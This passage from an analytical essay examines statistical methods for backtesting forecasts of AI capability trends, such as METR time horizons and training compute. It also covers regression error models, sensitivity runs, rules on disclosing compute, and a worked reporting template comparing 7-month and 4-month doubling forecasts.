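The problem in the last row is the most serious. Deming regression assumes that every departure from the line is measurement error. But AI models with equal compute also differ because their developers use different data and algorithms, so the method overcorrects. A hierarchical model has a separate term for those differences, but it requires more assumptions.

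Costa would have preferred to link METR's two task suites with a Bayesian or Deming-style model, if comparable uncertainty estimates had been available for both. METR publishes intervals for both suites, but they describe how much a horizon might change with an entirely new set of tasks. The two suites also share many tasks, so their errors are correlated, while the simple Deming formula assumes uncorrelated errors.

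### Adding error in human task times

METR's horizons suit a hierarchical model because they depend on uncertain task lengths. METR had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks in its January suite that were eight hours or longer, and the other 26 lengths were estimates.

A blog post, *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, fits a single model to METR's results. In the model, each task has its own difficulty, which is related to its human time, and AI ability follows a trend. The fit gives a doubling time of 4.3 months, with a 95% interval of 3.7 to 5.1. According to the post, its intervals are too narrow because the model treats human times as exact. In the comments, a statistician who works with METR passed on a figure from memory: among some tasks with both an estimated and a measured time, only about 60% of the estimates were within a factor of 3 of the measured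 time.

A data science student then added the missing layer. The student widened the assumed standard deviation of the estimates from a factor of 2.2 to 3.5, in line with the 60% figure, and the results changed little. This is weak evidence, because the student's summary gives no new doubling time and nobody appears to have reviewed the work. METR later found that 80% of estimates were within a factor of 4, which implies that about 70% are within a factor of 3, so the wider setting was probably too pessimistic.

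The result is plausible because every AI model attempts the same tasks. An error in a task's recorded length affects all of them, so much of the error moves the whole trend up or down without changing its slope. The strongest models are the exception, since their horizons depend on a few long tasks whose recorded lengths are probably too high.

METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) estimated that effect with a method called SIMEX, short for "simulate and extrapolate". METR added extra random error to the task lengths, made 200 simulated datasets at each level of error, and measured how the horizons changed. It then extended the pattern back to zero error. For Claude Opus 4.6, doubling the error variance raised the fitted horizon by about 57%, so removing the error lowers it by 36%. The extrapolation is fragile, because the same extra error raised the horizon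 by anywhere from 0% to 150% in individual simulations.

Suppose only the newest model in a two-year series needed that correction. A doubling time of 4.0 months, measured between the first and last models, would then become 4.5 months, which is still inside the interval of 3.7 to 5.1 months.

The choice of trend makes a larger difference to long-range forecasts. In the blog post, steady exponential growth and three other curves fitted METR's data about equally well. With exponential growth, AI reaches a 125-year horizon in July 2032 on average, but with a quadratic curve it does so in December 2029. Better error terms would widen the range of dates for both curves without showing which curve is right.

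### Does the ranking hold?

A sensitivity run repeats the backtest with one assumption changed. It requires less statistical work than a hierarchical model and is easier for readers to follow. The three most useful kinds here repeat the test for each confidence class, with each source left out in turn, and with a plausible bias added to the data.

For bias, the most informative result is how much of it would reverse the ranking of the forecasts. Suppose three years of records show compute growing 4.7-fold a year, and an analyst is comparing forecasts of fourfold and fivefold growth. The fivefold forecast is closer to the records. But if the last records are just 16% too high relative to the first, which few analysts could rule out, the two forecasts are equally good.

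Analysts should choose the runs before they see the results, or they may keep only those that suit them. The runs also share most of their data, so doing better in nine out of ten doesn't make a forecast 90% likely to be better.

Dropping the uncertain records can replace random error with bias. Suppose an analyst has equal numbers of closed and open models spread over the same dates. Compute for the closed models grew fivefold a year, and their records are Speculative. Compute for the open models grew 3.5-fold a year, and their records are Confident. If the analyst drops the Speculative records, the fitted growth is 3.5-fold a year, which is precise but wrong for the frontier.

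Giving the poor records less weight hardly helps. When the weights depend only on measurement error, a Confident record counts about ten times as much as a Speculative one, and the fitted growth is 3.6-fold. The analyst needs a separate trend for closed models, even though its range will be much wider.

Models with no estimate at all need different treatment because, as Costa points out, they aren't a random sample. One option is to fill each gap first with a low value and then with a high one. If the ranking is the same both times, the missing data probably don't matter.

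### Better measurements

Statistical corrections can't replace good data, and when a benchmark changes, the most useful data come from running the same AI systems on the old and new versions. Costa estimates that an 80% chance of detecting a 10% change in slope would require 23 systems for the link between MMLU and MMLU-Pro and 31 for METR's two suites. Both figures assume the same noise and spread of scores as in Costa's small samples. Testers could widen the spread by choosing very weak and very strong systems, and doubling it would cut the 31 to about ten.

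METR's January revision shows how such tests can separate the causes of a change. METR had replaced both its tasks and the software that runs them, so it ran three models on the new tasks with both the old and the new software. Each model's horizon differed by no more than 3 minutes between the two. This result and a similar comparison on the old tasks showed that the software accounted for only a small share of the revision.

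METR retested only 14 of its 33 earlier models, partly because companies had withdrawn some of the others. Nobody can withdraw an open-weight model from people who have already downloaded it. Costa suggests that testers run a permanent panel of open models on every new version of a benchmark. The panel would not cover the strongest closed models, so developers would still need to keep some old models available to evaluators.

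Fixed test budgets would help in a similar way. A tester could publish one series of results using the same harness and token limit every year, and another using the best setup available at the time. The gap between the two would show how much improvements in elicitation had added to the scores.

A second independent evaluator would reveal errors that one organisation can't find in its own work. If METR and another group measured the same ten systems with different tasks, the average difference between their results would show how much the estimates depend on the method used. Analysts could use that difference as a measured value for the source term in a hierarchical model, though it wouldn't show which group was right.

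### Who has to disclose training compute?

The EU's AI Act (2024) already requires providers of general-purpose models to record the computing resources used in training and to give this documentation to the EU's AI Office or national authorities on request. Many open models are exempt from these documentation rules. Providers must also notify the European Commission when a model's training compute passes 10^25 FLOP. Under the Commission's 2025 guidelines, compute estimates should be accurate to within 30%, or about 0.11 on the log10 scale. That is a much narrower margin than in Epoch AI's Confident class, but the Act doesn't require developers to publish the figure.

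California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (2025) covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations, counting later finetuning and reinforcement learning towards the total. Developers must publish a report when they release such a model, but they don't have to disclose the compute total. They must also report serious safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services, and the largest developers must publish a safety framework and summaries of their risk assessments. New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect in January 2027, also focuses on published safety plans and incident reports to the state.

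Developers have a reasonable case for secrecy. A rival who knew a new model's compute could work out how efficient its training was and whether its improvement came from better algorithms or a larger budget. California's law lets companies redact trade secrets from what they publish, and the EU's authorities must protect confidential information.

The case for keeping compute secret is much weaker for old models, and a backtest needs only old figures. Developers could publish each model's compute two years after release, when it would be of little use to competitors, and they could round it. Rounding to the nearest power of ten produces errors with a standard deviation of about 0.29 on the log10 scale, the same as Epoch AI's Confident class. Even rounded figures would be a large improvement for closed models that have no estimate now, provided that every developer took part and used the same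 definition of compute.

If developers refuse even that, a regulator or evaluator with access to the exact figures could run the backtest and publish only the result. Outsiders would have to trust that body's work, as they do with METR's redacted assessment of Anthropic.

### A completed reporting template

Costa lists six things a forecast should report: the target, the benchmark version and how it links to earlier ones, the test conditions, the available data and what is missing, the independence of the sources, and a backtest procedure fixed in advance. The template below adds the data vintage and the sensitivity runs. It tests METR's original trend, a doubling every 7 months, against an invented alternative of a doubling every 4 months.

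| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Target | 50% time horizon of Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025 |
| Starting point | Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released nine months earlier |
| Outcome vintage | METR's values of January 2026 |
| Test conditions | METR's suite of 228 tasks, new software |
| Predictions | 146 minutes (7-month doubling) and 285 minutes (4-month doubling) |
| Observed value | 320 minutes, 95% interval 170 to 729 |
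| Error outside the interval | Human task times; choice of curve |
| Missing data | No open-weight models |
| Independence | One evaluator and one outcome |
| Scoring rule | Smaller gap on a log scale |
| Limits of the procedure | The rival forecast and the runs were not fixed in advance |

The sensitivity runs use METR's other published values and its later corrections. Each of the last three runs applies a correction to Opus 4.5 alone, which is the least favorable case for the 4-month forecast.

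| Run | 7-month forecast | 4-month forecast | Observed (minutes) | Closer forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main result | 146 | 285 | 320 | 4-month |
| Old tasks and software | 137 | 266 | 289 | 4-month |
| Old tasks, new software | 144 | 281 | 270 | 4-month |
| 20% lower, the most that METR's March correction changed recent models | 146 | 285 | 256 | 4-month |
| 36% lower, the SIMEX correction for Opus 4.6 | 146 | 285 | 205 | Nearly equal |
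| Both corrections | 146 | 285 | 164 | 7-month |

The entry for the verdict would read: "The 4-month forecast is closer, unless the recorded horizon of Opus 4.5 is more than 57% too high relative to that of Claude 3.7 Sonnet." An error that large is possible, since it would put the true horizon of Opus 4.5 at about 204 minutes, which is inside METR's interval. The correction for noise in the last run is probably too large, because Opus 4.5 is further from the limit of the task suite than Opus 4.6 and should need less correction.
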